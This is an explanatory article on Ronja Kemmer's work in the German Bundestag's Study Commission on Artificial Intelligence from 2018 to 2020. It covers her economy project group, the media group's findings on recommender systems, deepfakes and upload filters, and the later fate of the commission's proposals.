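# Ronja Kemmer in the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

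## How the commission was organized and what Kemmer's office was

Ronja Kemmer is a German economist and politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). She sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from December 2014 to May 2026 and then became chief information officer of the state of Baden-Württemberg. From September 2018 to October 2020, she was the lead member (Obfrau) on the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence for the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. In the commission, members of parliament and outside experts worked together for two years to determine what AI would change in Germany and what lawmakers should do about it.

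Kemmer has also worked on technology policy outside the commission. According to the curriculum vitae she published in February 2026, she studied economics in Tübingen, Lund, Hohenheim and Pavia and finished her master's degree in late 2015, when she was already a member of parliament. In September 2020, while the commission was still at work, she joined the supervisory board of the Agentur für Sprunginnovationen, an agency in Leipzig for breakthrough innovation. She was Obfrau again from December 2021 to February 2025, in the Bundestag's committee on digital affairs. In April 2025 she became a deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group, responsible for research, technology and digital policy. She moved to state government in 2026. Komm.ONE, an IT provider for municipalities, reported that the state wanted to combine its digital and IT strategies under Kemmer, the designated chief information officer,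 who was also to become chief digital officer. By August she was in charge of digitalization at the state's interior ministry, according to the Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Digitalchefin des Landes will Behördengänge so einfach machen wie Online-Banking* (2026).

### From the coalition's plan to the first meeting

The Bundestag sets up a study commission (Enquete-Kommission) to prepare decisions on a broad subject. The commission hears experts, discusses the subject, and writes a report with recommendations. It passes no laws, and neither the government nor the Bundestag has to follow its recommendations. This worried some members of parliament while the AI commission was still sitting. In a written question, which the Bundestag (2020) printed with the government's answer in April of that year, they urged the government to act on the recommendations promptly, since others might otherwise settle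 matters in the meantime in ways that ran against the common good. In the English executive summary of the final report, the Bundestag (2020) listed several parallel efforts, including the update of the federal government's AI strategy, the work of the government's Data Ethics Commission and the European Commission's White Paper on AI.

The two governing groups, CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), proposed the commission. On 7 and 8 May 2018, their executives resolved to introduce a motion in June and seek a vote before the summer recess. Much of their resolution, the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), is about industry. The groups wanted Germany to take the lead in AI innovation and turn research results into products faster, particularly in small and medium-sized companies. They also wanted the commission to consider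 whether there are areas of life where using AI is ethically indefensible or ethically required, what happens when a machine decides faster or supposedly more rationally than a person, and how far the authority to decide must stay with humans. In the same sentence, they asked for a balanced discussion and for one that put the opportunities in the foreground.

The Bundestag voted to set up the commission on 28 June 2018. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's press release that day, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke, both in opposition, had joined CDU/CSU and SPD as sponsors. The Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen) and the right-wing AfD were not sponsors, but both took seats in the commission. The coalition's title in May had referred to AI's "societal responsibility and economic potential", and the final title added social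 and ecological potential.

The official English summary puts the founding on 26 June, which is probably the date on the printed motion. A motion by the same four groups for a commission on vocational training, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), bears that date. The AI commission held its first meeting on 27 September 2018 with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble present, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018).

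### Members, project groups and sessions

The commission had nineteen members of the Bundestag and nineteen expert members, specialists from outside parliament who were each nominated by a parliamentary group. Daniela Kolbe, an SPD member of the Bundestag, chaired it. Two other members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD politician René Röspel, later compiled passages from the final report for trade union readers. In the preface, Schröder and Röspel (2020) counted 94 sessions of the commission and its project groups over the two years.

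The project groups were six subgroups, each of which examined AI in one field and wrote its own part of the report. Every parliamentary group chaired one of them. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June 2020, has the following chairs:

| Project group | Phase | Chair | Parliamentary group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the economy | first | Ronja Kemmer | CDU/CSU |
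| AI and the state | first | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Die Linke |
| AI and health | first | Anna Christmann | Greens |
| AI and work, education, research | second | René Röspel | SPD |
| AI and mobility | second | Daniela Kluckert | FDP |
| AI and media | second | Joana Cotar | AfD |

Three project groups worked at a time. The first phase ended around the turn of 2019 to 2020. The economy group's provisional results, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), are dated 18 December 2019. The media group's provisional results, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), are dated 7 September 2020. The commission published the short versions from all three second-phase groups on 25 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). Kemmer thus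 belonged to one project group in each phase, chairing the first and serving as an ordinary member of the second under an AfD chair.

The Covid-19 pandemic reached Germany during the second phase. The project groups moved to video conferences, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. The commission cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland and dropped its plan for focus groups. In spring 2020 it opened a digital platform where citizens could talk to its members, and it added a chapter on AI and the virus to the final report.

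Sessions of the full commission were partly public. The eighteenth, on Monday 10 February 2020, was on a subject close to the centre of the regulatory dispute. The agenda that the Bundestag (2020) issued five days before has four matters under its first item: classification, bias (systematic unfairness in what a system produces), a model of risk classes, and the control of algorithms. A risk-class model sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and attaches stricter duties to the higher classes. Five people were to give opening talks:

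- Katharina Zweig, a professor and expert member of the commission
- Roberto Zicari of the Z-Inspection initiative
- Rebekka Weiss of Bitkom, the association of the digital industry
- Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organization that scrutinizes automated decisions
- Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organizations

The public part was scheduled to run from 13:30 to about 15:30. The agenda put "questions and discussion" in the closed part that followed, so the audience could expect to hear the speakers but not the members' exchange with them. This limits what the public part can show about individual members' views, including Kemmer's. The afternoon was to end with internal business, including reports from the three project groups then at work.

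The commission did not agree on risk classes. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended sorting AI systems into such classes generally and in advance, but the idea was "controversial" among the study commission's members, according to the executive summary. They instead recommended reviewing each sector's existing rules and extending them where the use of AI creates additional risk, with supervision mainly by authorities that already know the sector. Schröder and Röspel reprint a similar recommendation to avoid blanket suspicion of AI systems and limit requirements to high-risk applications.

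### What an Obfrau does

Each parliamentary group has one lead member in a committee or commission, called an Obmann or, if a woman, an Obfrau. The lead member coordinates the group's other members and negotiates with the other groups' lead members. Together, the lead members are called the Obleute, and they handle much of a commission's procedure in their meetings. For example, under the second item on the agenda of 10 February 2020, Kolbe was to report on a meeting where the Obleute had discussed, among other things, how to write the general part of the final report. As Obfrau, Kemmer had a say in how the report was written, beyond her work in two project groups.

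As Obfrau, Kemmer did not chair the commission. Some English speaker biographies mistakenly call her its "chairwoman", which is understandable because English has no settled word for Obfrau and she did chair a project group. The SPD held both offices and gave them to different people, with Kolbe as chair and Röspel as Obmann. The Bundestag's programme for the public presentation on 28 September 2020, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), also distinguishes the two roles. Kolbe was to open the event as chair of the commission. Kemmer was to sum up for the CDU/CSU group almost two hours later, in a quarter of an hour shared with speakers from the FDP and Die Linke.

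The fullest list of the people Kemmer coordinated is in the signatures to two dissenting opinions in the final report. Besides Kemmer, the members of the Bundestag were Marc Biadacz, Hansjörg Durz, Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer, Claudia Schmidtke, Nadine Schön and Andreas Steier. The expert members were Susanne Dehmel, Wolfgang Ecker, Alexander Filipović, Antonio Krüger, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow and Sebastian Wieczorek. Tina Klüwer, another outside specialist on the CDU/CSU side, signed neither opinion but sat with Kemmer in both project groups. Five more CDU/CSU names (Christoph Bernstiel, Hans-Peter Friedrich, Jana Schimke, Felix Schreiner and Tino Sorge) appear only in the list of project groups.

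The group's coordinator did not command its members. Fourteen people signed the group's dissent on data and data law, but only twelve signed the one on media markets. The two who did not sign the second, Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow, were expert members who sat in the commission's media group. The dissent does not give their reasons, but an expert member could evidently stay out of a position that all the politicians of the nominating group supported.

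### The final report as a document

The commission's final report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700 and runs to about 800 pages. It opens with a summary and a chapter on the commission's brief and working methods. A general part follows, with ten chapters on the meaning of the term AI, data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and the pandemic. The reports of the six project groups come after that. The two parts were written in roughly the reverse order, since the project groups discussed their fields first and the commission then gathered the topics that cut across them into the general part.

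Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissenting opinions in the report and 6 replies to them. A dissenting opinion (Sondervotum) is a text by members who disagree with a passage that the majority adopted. Röspel said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the 38 members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also quarrelled". In the executive summary alone, members dissented from three of the seven thematic chapters. CDU/CSU members objected to the chapters on data and on people and society, and members of Die Linke to the one on business and work. Because dissents were so common, the lack of one from Kemmer is some evidence of her view of a passage, but weak evidence. It shows that she let the passage stand, perhaps as part of a bargain. Each dissent she did sign had at least eleven other signatories.

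The commission "deliberately refrained from defining AI". Members had criticized the term itself as awkward, emotionally charged and apt to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. The general part of the report instead describes AI systems as intelligent systems that humans design out of hardware, software or both to solve complex problems and tasks in interaction with the digital or physical world. They take in data, process and analyse it, and then behave in a way suited to the task. This description would be circular as a definition, since it explains artificial intelligence by way of "intelligent systems". The report is mainly about learning systems, in which the configuration that humans supply is only a starting point and the system trains on data to find out how to solve the problem. From there on, the report uses "AI system" to mean a learning system.

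In the general part, the commission set aside human-level AI to concentrate on "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistic within the next few years. Its members reasoned, in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, that no AI system of the day came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near AI could ever come, and that human-level AI was very unlikely in the short or medium term.

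The executive summary does not discuss loss of control in the sense of AI systems escaping human direction altogether. Its closest points are about people: AI should preserve, and if possible strengthen, people's control over how they live and act; researchers should find out whether officials ever contradict an AI system's recommendations; and the government should work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a scorecard at the front of the trade union selection, Schröder gave the commission a green light on the demand that AI be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times, but that demand appears in a list about working life, alongside works councils and employee data protection. The full 800 pages may discuss loss of control, since the summary is only sixteen pages long and two members on the SPD side compiled the trade union selection for its relevance to work.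 However, the commission had little reason to address the subject because it had limited itself to weak AI.

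## The project group on AI and the economy, which Kemmer chaired

The project group on AI and the economy covered industry and production, finance, services and innovation. It met from February to September 2019 under Kemmer's chairmanship and wrote a partial report, which became a chapter of the final report. The Bundestag published a seven-page summary of the provisional results on 18 December 2019. Whole paragraphs of it appear unchanged in the final report ten months later, so it is a fair guide to the group's conclusions. The summary gives the position of the majority of members but does not quote Kemmer or record how she voted, and a chair may have to accept compromises that she would not have written herself.

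### Members and method

When the summary came out, the group had thirteen full members and three deputies:

| Parliamentary group | Members of the Bundestag | Expert members |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Ronja Kemmer (chair), Hansjörg Durz, Jan Metzler | Wolfgang Ecker, Tina Klüwer |
| SPD | Arno Klare, Falko Mohrs | Lothar Schröder |
| AfD | Joana Cotar | Knut Löschke |
| FDP | Mario Brandenburg (deputy) | Aljoscha Burchardt |
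| Die Linke | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo (deputy) |
| Greens | Danyal Bayaz, Dieter Janecek (deputy) | none |

By June 2020 Röspel had joined as a deputy for the SPD, according to the Bundestag's membership list. The CDU/CSU held five of the thirteen full seats. It could reach a majority with its coalition partner, the SPD, but needed at least two opposition votes when the SPD disagreed.

At first, the members' views on AI differed widely. Some saw it mainly as an opportunity for productivity, value creation and sustainability. Others feared that it would worsen what they saw as digitalization's harmful effects on social justice, the labour market and people's chances to take part in society. Both sides could cite studies, but neither had data that everyone accepted, such as reliable forecasts of productivity growth or figures that separated the effects of AI from those of digitalization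 in general.

The group therefore began by reviewing the facts and agreeing on a goal, a shared picture of Germany in 2030. It worked through scenarios for start-ups, mid-sized firms and large companies, considering the situation and options of each. Its main work was an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, which examined how far AI had come in manufacturing, trade, finance and insurance, and agriculture, again considering the three sizes of company.

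The members wrote much of the final report's picture of 2030 in the past tense, as if looking back. Schröder and Röspel reprint long passages of it. In that picture, German AI has become a trademark, and the country no longer has to buy all its applications and infrastructure abroad. AI has replaced tasks rather than people. Computer science and data science are established school subjects, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, has fallen. Germany is proud of two "moonshots", or highly ambitious projects, for which the group suggested smooth simultaneous translation and longer, healthier lives through targeted diagnosis and treatment.

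Schröder and Röspel chose their passages for trade union readers, so the social goals may be more prominent in their selection than in the chapter as a whole. Still, both camps could support a picture in which companies are competitive, employees have a say in how AI is introduced and inequality falls. They did not have to decide in that chapter which goal should give way when two conflict.

### Strong research and slow uptake

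The group believed Germany had outstanding basic research on AI, a national strategy and many companies investing their own money, but AI had not yet reached the economy at large. Its chapter in the final report cites an economics ministry study in which only 5 percent of companies said they used AI and 75 percent said it was irrelevant to them.

Other figures from the time are similar. In the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the project group on work, education and research put the share of companies using AI in 2020 at six percent, with another 22 percent testing it or at least considering it. *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Deutschen Wirtschaft*, a representative survey, counted about 17,500 firms that used AI in 2019, using a very broad definition of AI. By 2025 uptake was much higher. The charts in a Bitkom survey (2025) show 215 of the 604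 companies as AI users, a little over a third. The samples differ, so this is only a rough measure of the growth.

The group thought that the slow uptake was due partly to a lack of money but mainly to a lack of awareness, among both sellers and potential users of AI. The 75 percent figure fits that explanation well, since a firm that considers AI irrelevant will not adopt it just because a subsidy is available. Even so, the majority mainly called for the state to put more money into AI and to target it better at start-ups, applied research, the transfer of results to mid-sized firms, and infrastructure.

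The federal government planned to spend €3 billion on AI by 2025. The group acknowledged that this was more than France or Britain planned, but considered it little compared with countries outside Europe. It cited €12.8 billion planned by the Chinese city of Tianjin alone and up to €16 billion by the Chinese company Alibaba. Both figures come from a comparison of national AI strategies by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a political foundation close to the CDU.

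The figures are not directly comparable. Alibaba's money was a company's investment, while the €3 billion was federal funding and excluded spending by German companies. The group also gave no period for the Chinese plans, and a city may not spend all the money it announces. The figures support the claim that some Chinese actors had far larger ambitions, but they cannot show how much Germany should have spent.

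A minority in the group objected to the demand itself. In its view, public money should fund only the development and use of AI that serves the common good, not AI as such. The summary does not name these members. Butollo, Die Linke's deputy expert, may have been one of them, since he later argued along similar lines. *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl*, which he wrote with Görnemann, calls for investment in alternatives oriented to the common good and for publicly run language models.

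The final report partly accommodated the minority. In one passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the group wanted strategic funding for fields of application that promise a benefit to society "or" lasting economic value. The "or" accommodates both sides, since a profitable application with no particular social use would still qualify. Elsewhere in the chapter, the members warned that promoting AI for economic reasons alone would make the principles that had so far sustained the community secondary.

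The members put off formal dissent until the final report. Die Linke's members then dissented from the part of the executive summary on business and work.

### Measuring progress and winning trust

Because the members had lacked reliable data themselves, they recommended that the state collect data on the economic effects of AI in Germany, and if possible in Europe, in a database that would inform decisions. They also wanted quantitative or qualitative indicators for each goal of the national AI strategy, so that the government could measure its progress. For the goal of bringing AI into mid-sized firms, for example, it could check each year how many of them used it. The group wanted to link this monitoring to existing comparisons by the OECD, the EU and the G20, and to have it support a central body for AI policy with the power to give instructions.

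A second set of recommendations was about "AI made in Germany" and an independent European path between the United States and China. The group wanted binding standards for law, ethics and data that would still let companies grow across borders. It warned that a pioneer in ethics had little prospect of success without technical skill, robust infrastructure and business models that can grow. The group saw three main weaknesses: pilot projects did not grow quickly into large ones, the expansion of digital infrastructure was late, and Europe depended on others for computing power and cloud services. It called for a European network of trustworthy data and cloud infrastructure based on open standards, but was not ready to give a final verdict on GAIA-X, the economics ministry's project for such a network.

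To win the public's trust, the group proposed an information campaign and considered labels for AI. The members thought a quality seal that the German AI association had developed in 2019 would be suitable if it had broader support and more concrete criteria. They also suggested an international system of classes for AI products and services, comparable to the energy labels on household appliances, so that buyers could compare products without understanding the technology.

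The analogy is imperfect because fairness and transparency have no unit of measurement, unlike the electricity use behind an energy label, which a laboratory can measure. The same AI system may also be harmless in one use and harmful in another.

The group had a related dispute over whether AI systems are value-neutral, an "empty shell" that people fill with good or bad purposes. If they are, buyers learn little from a label on the product, and rules should mainly address how people use it, but if developers' choices already favour some outcomes, it makes sense to examine the system itself. The group did not settle the question. In a passage of the ethics chapter that Schröder and Röspel reprint, however, the commission wrote that technology always carries the values of its developers, including those who train learning systems.

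The group saw great potential in a "Sustainable AI" brand, again on the condition that concrete requirements could be defined and enforced. It wanted AI funding and research to follow the principles of Germany's national sustainability strategy. Its main environmental concern was electricity use. It recommended support for energy-efficient systems, incentives to use resources sparingly, and closer coordination of AI and energy policy. The general part of the final report cites a magazine's estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about five times a car's lifetime emissions.

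### Start-ups, shared data and competition law

The group wrote that German researchers and companies still found it hard to turn scientific results into products. For start-ups, it recommended regional and thematic clusters, less bureaucracy, public procurement that favours innovation, and venture capital through funds of funds. A fund of funds invests in several venture capital funds, which choose the start-ups, so the state can add capital without picking companies itself. Mid-sized firms would get advice from competence centres and AI trainers, and help finding suitable technology and training their staff. The group also proposed a nationwide standard contract so that universities and companies would not have to negotiate patents and other rights from scratch each time they worked together.

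Many of these firms would also need data. This is a competition problem, according to the general part of the final report. A company with a large stock of data can make better use of AI, which strengthens its position and makes it increasingly hard for rivals without such data to catch up. Smaller companies could pool their data, but an agreement between competitors to do so may break competition law, and many companies hold back because they do not know what the law allows.

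Kemmer's group wanted incentives for sharing data, data pools that their members could run as cooperatives, and platforms for particular industries. It recommended changes to competition law that would give companies better practical control over their own data, set clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms and make cooperation legally safer. It thought legal questions about data pooling needed an answer at European level.

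The group discussed two further ideas more cautiously. One was the data trustee, a neutral party that holds data for others and controls who may use it. The other was a duty for companies with public contracts to share data as open data if they provided essential public services or had privileged access to data.

### The dispute over data protection

In its account of Europe's weaknesses, the majority also saw obstacles to collecting and processing personal data, and too many rules for media and telecommunications services. In a footnote, the SPD and the Greens rejected the view that protecting personal data in Germany and Europe was an obstacle. Without the four full members from the SPD and the Greens, the CDU/CSU still needed votes from the AfD, the FDP or Die Linke for a majority of the full seats, so Kemmer's parliamentary group cannot have approved the passage alone.

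In a motion of November 2018, before the project group first met, the Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2018) called a consistent legal framework a precondition for AI that would last, not a brake on it. They too wanted an independent European path and rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China. Kemmer's group therefore agreed on a European path, but its members had two rather different ideas of what that meant. The Greens saw strict rules as part of what would make European AI worth having, while the majority also wanted good rules but counted some of the existing ones among the reasons Europe was behind.

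The group's recommendations were milder than this disagreement might suggest. The European Commission was due to review the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The group wanted to wait for that review and for comments from industry and consumer associations before deciding whether any reform was necessary. Any reform would aim to help companies, especially start-ups, apply the GDPR correctly. The group named uniform criteria for the supervisory authorities and model documents for each industry as possible measures. A small firm could then adapt a ready-made document instead of paying for its own legal opinion, and would face the same reading of the law in every German state. Neither measure would take away any rights from the people whose data the firm uses.

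In the general part of the final report, the commission recommended keeping the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and clearing up uncertainties through codes of conduct and certification. CDU/CSU members, including Kemmer, still signed a dissent on data and data law.

### The regulatory sandbox

The group called regulatory sandboxes a central measure for getting research into practice faster. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting with loosened rules for trying out a new technology. The group's examples were a hospital, a training firm and a motorway. Researchers would run real experiments there, and the looser rules would let them test results that so far existed only in theory. What worked would serve as a model for further research and development.

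The summary does not specify which rules would be loosened, but the general part of the final report names the laws likely to apply to an AI system in each of these places. In a hospital, it would be the EU's regulation on medical devices. If researchers had built a system that looks for early signs of disease in scans, a sandbox could let one hospital try it in its daily work before it was ready for general sale, with doctors checking each result. Other hospitals could then learn from what went wrong.

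A company that takes on apprentices might use an AI system to adapt tasks to what each apprentice can already do. The system would have to record how well they work. Rules on employee data protection, occupational safety and the works council's rights would all apply. A regulatory sandbox that loosened those rules would take protection away from young employees who depend on the company for their qualification, and the trade unionists in the commission are unlikely to have agreed to that.

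For motorways, the relevant law is the Road Traffic Act. Testing self-driving cars there affects people who are not taking part in the test. A hospital can ask patients for consent and give those who refuse the usual treatment, but other drivers on the same road cannot opt out unless the authorities close it or put up signs well in advance.

The three examples therefore need different safeguards. The group required the experiments to be controlled, but the summary does not specify who would supervise them, who would pay for damage or how long an exemption would last. A sandbox's success depends on these details, because exemptions that are too generous leave the public bearing the risk of the research, while overly narrow ones give researchers little advantage over an ordinary trial.

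The government did not fill in these details. In spring 2020 the Greens asked it seven questions about the economy group's proposals, including those for an analysis of strengths and weaknesses and for data trustees. They did not ask about sandboxes or the GDPR review, and they wrote about data that cannot be traced to a person where the group had written about better access to data. The government answered in *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) that it neither acted on interim reports nor assessed them in public.

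### The risks the group saw

The members mentioned several risks in the summary, though not in a separate list. These were damage to social justice, the labour market and people's chances to take part in society, as well as high energy use, the power of dominant platforms and Germany's dependence on foreign technology. The members attributed the public's mixed feelings about AI partly to concerns about safety, data protection, transparency and discrimination. In the final report's chapter, they added the danger of injury where people and machines move in the same space.

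These risks do not include loss of human control over AI. The closest passages concern everyday use, which fits the commission's focus on weak AI. The members wrote that if nobody can explain a system's results, this can be a reason not to use it, or to use it only within narrow limits to support a human. In their picture of 2030, companies have committed to leaving the final decision and responsibility with people.

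### What became of the funding target and the sandboxes

The government raised the funding target from €3 billion to €5 billion when it updated the AI strategy in December 2020. Sandboxes took longer, becoming part of European law with the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act gives them a different emphasis. According to Botta (2026), in *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, they are meant to help providers develop AI systems with legal certainty under an authority's supervision. Germany's implementing law followed only in 2026. The Bundestag's digital committee, by then chaired by Durz, recommended it on 10 June with the votes of CDU/CSU and SPD, against the AfD and the Greens, while Die Linke abstained (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). The law has applied since 29 July and includes measures to promote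 innovation, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). North Rhine-Westphalia now wants to be the first German state with its own AI sandbox. Botta supports the idea but expects the draft to cause legal uncertainty, because it separates supervision inside the sandbox from later market surveillance and also divides data protection oversight. The Bundestag also passed a separate law that lets public authorities test new technologies. Menhard (2026), in *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, objects that it violates democratic principles, scientific standards and transparency.

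## The project group on AI and media, of which Kemmer was a member

In October 2019 Kemmer became an ordinary member of the project group on AI and media, whose full title added "social media, opinion formation and democracy". The group examined how AI was changing journalism, media policy and the way people form political opinions. It met until July 2020 and, like the economy group, first published a summary that gives only the majority's position. Its chair, Joana Cotar, then of the AfD, had been a member of the economy group, which Kemmer chaired.

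The Bundestag lists these members in the summary of 7 September 2020:

| Parliamentary group | Members of the Bundestag | Expert members |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer | Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow |
| SPD | Saskia Esken (until January 2020), Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (from January 2020), Falko Mohrs (deputy, from June 2020) | Jan Kuhlen, Lena-Sophie Müller |
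| AfD | Joana Cotar (chair), Marc Jongen | none |
| FDP | Mario Brandenburg (deputy) | Aljoscha Burchardt |
| Die Linke | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig (deputy) |
| Greens | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann (deputy) |

There is no record of what Kemmer said or proposed in this group, so it is unclear which of its findings she argued for. When the commission presented its results in September 2020, the Bundestag's programme listed Burchardt, Müller and Müller-Lietzkow as the speakers on the panel that covered media. The media group worried mainly about public debate and free expression, while the economy group had worried about jobs, energy use and dependence on foreign technology.

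### How platforms choose the news

Nobody can read all the news in a day, so it has to be put in order. Editors in a traditional newsroom could do this with simple rules, such as a fixed sequence of sections with the most important articles first. Online, recommender systems do much of the sorting. In the media chapter of the final report, long passages of which Schröder and Röspel reprint, the group used this term for search engines and product suggestions as well as for the feeds of social networks and news apps. All of these systems look for patterns in human behaviour and order content accordingly. Some also personalize the order, using the traces each reader leaves to adapt it to that person's habits.

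The group saw a benefit in personalized recommendations, which help people find their way through an enormous supply of media and can draw them into political discussion. It objected that platforms show people whatever their systems predict will increase "engagement", mainly to place advertising based on behaviour. Newspapers and commercial television also depend on advertising, but they have neither the mass of personal data nor the AI to act on it. Users, researchers and supervisory authorities could not see how the systems worked. The group also pointed out that personalized selection had become the most common way for people aged 18 to 24 to get news.

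The best-known fear about such feeds is the filter bubble, in which people see only content that fits the opinions they already hold. The author Eli Pariser warned in 2011 that this might happen. The group cited a study from the University of Ulm that found that algorithmic filtering strengthens the effect and that people who get their news only from social media feeds run the greatest risk. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people who rely on a single kind of source are likely to have a narrow view of the news anyway.

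The group did not accept Pariser's idea in its strict form. It thought that other structures of communication could influence opinion on platforms more than algorithmic filtering does, and noted that nobody had systematically studied filter bubbles in Germany or Europe. It also considered that showing people opposing views might divide them further. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, the members wrote that one could assume personalized news prevents constructive argument with other opinions, and could see this as a potential danger to democracy, though they may have been reporting one side of the debate. They recommended that the state regulate only after researchers had established how common filter bubbles are and how they affect people. Until then, platforms could tell users that they were seeing filtered content and why.

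The group was less willing to wait for evidence before recommending limits on political microtargeting, in which a campaign collects information about people, predicts how they will respond and shows political advertising to selected groups. Although the effect on voting was just as uncertain and the group called research into it a most urgent task, it recommended binding limits on the personal data that campaigns may use. It compared this with election advertising by post, where such limits already exist. In the executive summary of the final report, the Bundestag specifies that the limits should apply both to the advertiser's choice of audience and to the platform's AI, which can narrow a broad audience to the people most likely to react.

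The media chapter also proposes assessing how critical each recommender system is, an idea close to the risk classes on which the commission as a whole could not agree. A system would count as more critical if it reached many people, personalized heavily, or was used by children or other specially protected groups.

### Deepfakes and social bots

A deepfake is a recording, made or altered with AI, in which real people appear to say or do things they never said or did. Programs for editing digital pictures and video had been available since the 1990s. According to the group, AI reduced the cost and effort of editing and made the results more precise, so that they no longer showed visible traces of it. Its members also expected that AI systems could quickly produce large numbers of false news texts, which people had previously had to write themselves.

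In response, the group proposed an independent body to help journalists, prosecutors, companies and ministries check where a recording came from, whether it was authentic and what it could prove. Germany already had people who could do this work, but they were scattered across research departments, newsrooms and the Federal Criminal Police Office. A central body would mean a local newspaper did not have to find its own forensic expert, although a false video could still spread widely before anyone had finished examining it. The group also wanted more money for research on detecting deepfakes and federal help for the states to teach media forensics at universities.

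The members found social bots harder to judge. These are programs that run accounts on social platforms, sometimes imitating human users, and some people build them to influence political discussion through comments. The group asked specialists from science, the security authorities and civil society whether AI-supported bots could be detected and whether they had any effect, and received very different answers. The group considered it highly unlikely, for technical reasons, that a bot could sway a political debate by constantly posting automatic text, because such debates depend on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. That judgement applied to the bots of 2020. Language models that can follow a conversation have since removed this technical obstacle, but it is still unclear whether such posts change anyone's mind.

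The draft of a new media treaty between the German states required operators to label automated posts from accounts that look like those of real people. The group recommended such labels only with reservations. Nobody could reliably identify bots, so readers might wrongly conclude that every unlabelled account belonged to a human.

### Filters for copyright and hate speech

Large platforms receive too many uploads and comments for people to check them all. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to act against unlicensed uploads of protected works, and many people expected platforms to use automatic filters. The group distinguished two tasks for such a filter. The first is to recognize that a clip comes from a particular film or song, even if someone has mirrored the picture or added noise. The group regarded this as largely solved. The second is to decide whether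 the upload breaks the law, which depends on context and existing licences. A filter may recognize a film scene but fail to detect that the uploader is quoting it in a review.

For this reason, the group strongly advised against the routine use of upload filters without human checks. The commission adopted this position in its executive summary, but accepted that filters may sort material before a person reviews it, and that platforms may delete content automatically only where it must be removed regardless of context.

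The group treated hate speech in much the same way. Platforms often applied their own rules inconsistently and without enough transparency, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave them as little as 24 hours after a complaint to remove or block unlawful content. That deadline was one reason to use algorithms, but the filters of the time were unreliable with irony, allusion, parody, quotation and the speech of particular social groups. The members wanted more research on how AI systems handle meaning, and insisted that filters must not block harmless comments. They also saw a risk that the state would in effect hand law enforcement over to algorithms and private companies. They did not explain how platforms could meet a deadline of hours with human reviewers alone, and having filters sort material first only partly solves that problem.

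### Automated writing in newsrooms

The group described a simple form of automated journalism. A program receives a table of traffic data, weather data or sports results, and an algorithm inserts the current names and figures into stock phrases from a database. Hoffmann (2020) reports in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the German weekly Jungle World, that programs produced a third of the news and texts at Bloomberg and that the Associated Press published computer-generated financial reports. Hoffmann also reports that the joint newsroom of two Stuttgart newspapers turned fine dust measurements into daily reports.

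The group thought that automation could give readers faster reports and coverage of niche subjects, such as minor sports. It expected research, conversations with informants, on-the-spot reporting and opinion pieces to remain human work for the time being. It was concerned that publishers under pressure to cut costs might use AI to save on staff rather than to free reporters for better work, which would speed up the move from investigative journalism to formats made for quick attention.

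The members recommended consistent labels for AI-generated texts, because a journalist's credibility depends partly on the name above the article. In the final report, they suggested an existing rule on automated stock market reports as a model for lawmakers. A label might also state whether a person had edited the text and, if so, who. They wanted guidelines for AI in journalism similar to the German Press Code, the profession's ethical rules.

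The group also proposed that public bodies release more of their data, because commercial providers held most of the data that automated writing needs. It wanted the large platforms to open interfaces through which journalists, scientists and market supervisors could access their data. It deferred decisions on who would get access to which data and how long they could store it.

### Public broadcasters, quality journalism and media literacy

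The group wanted media policy to support independent journalism and a public sphere with many voices. It also wanted public broadcasters to remain relevant to and accepted by all age groups and social classes. In its view, people should be able to find the content of publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media, including private ones, on every network.

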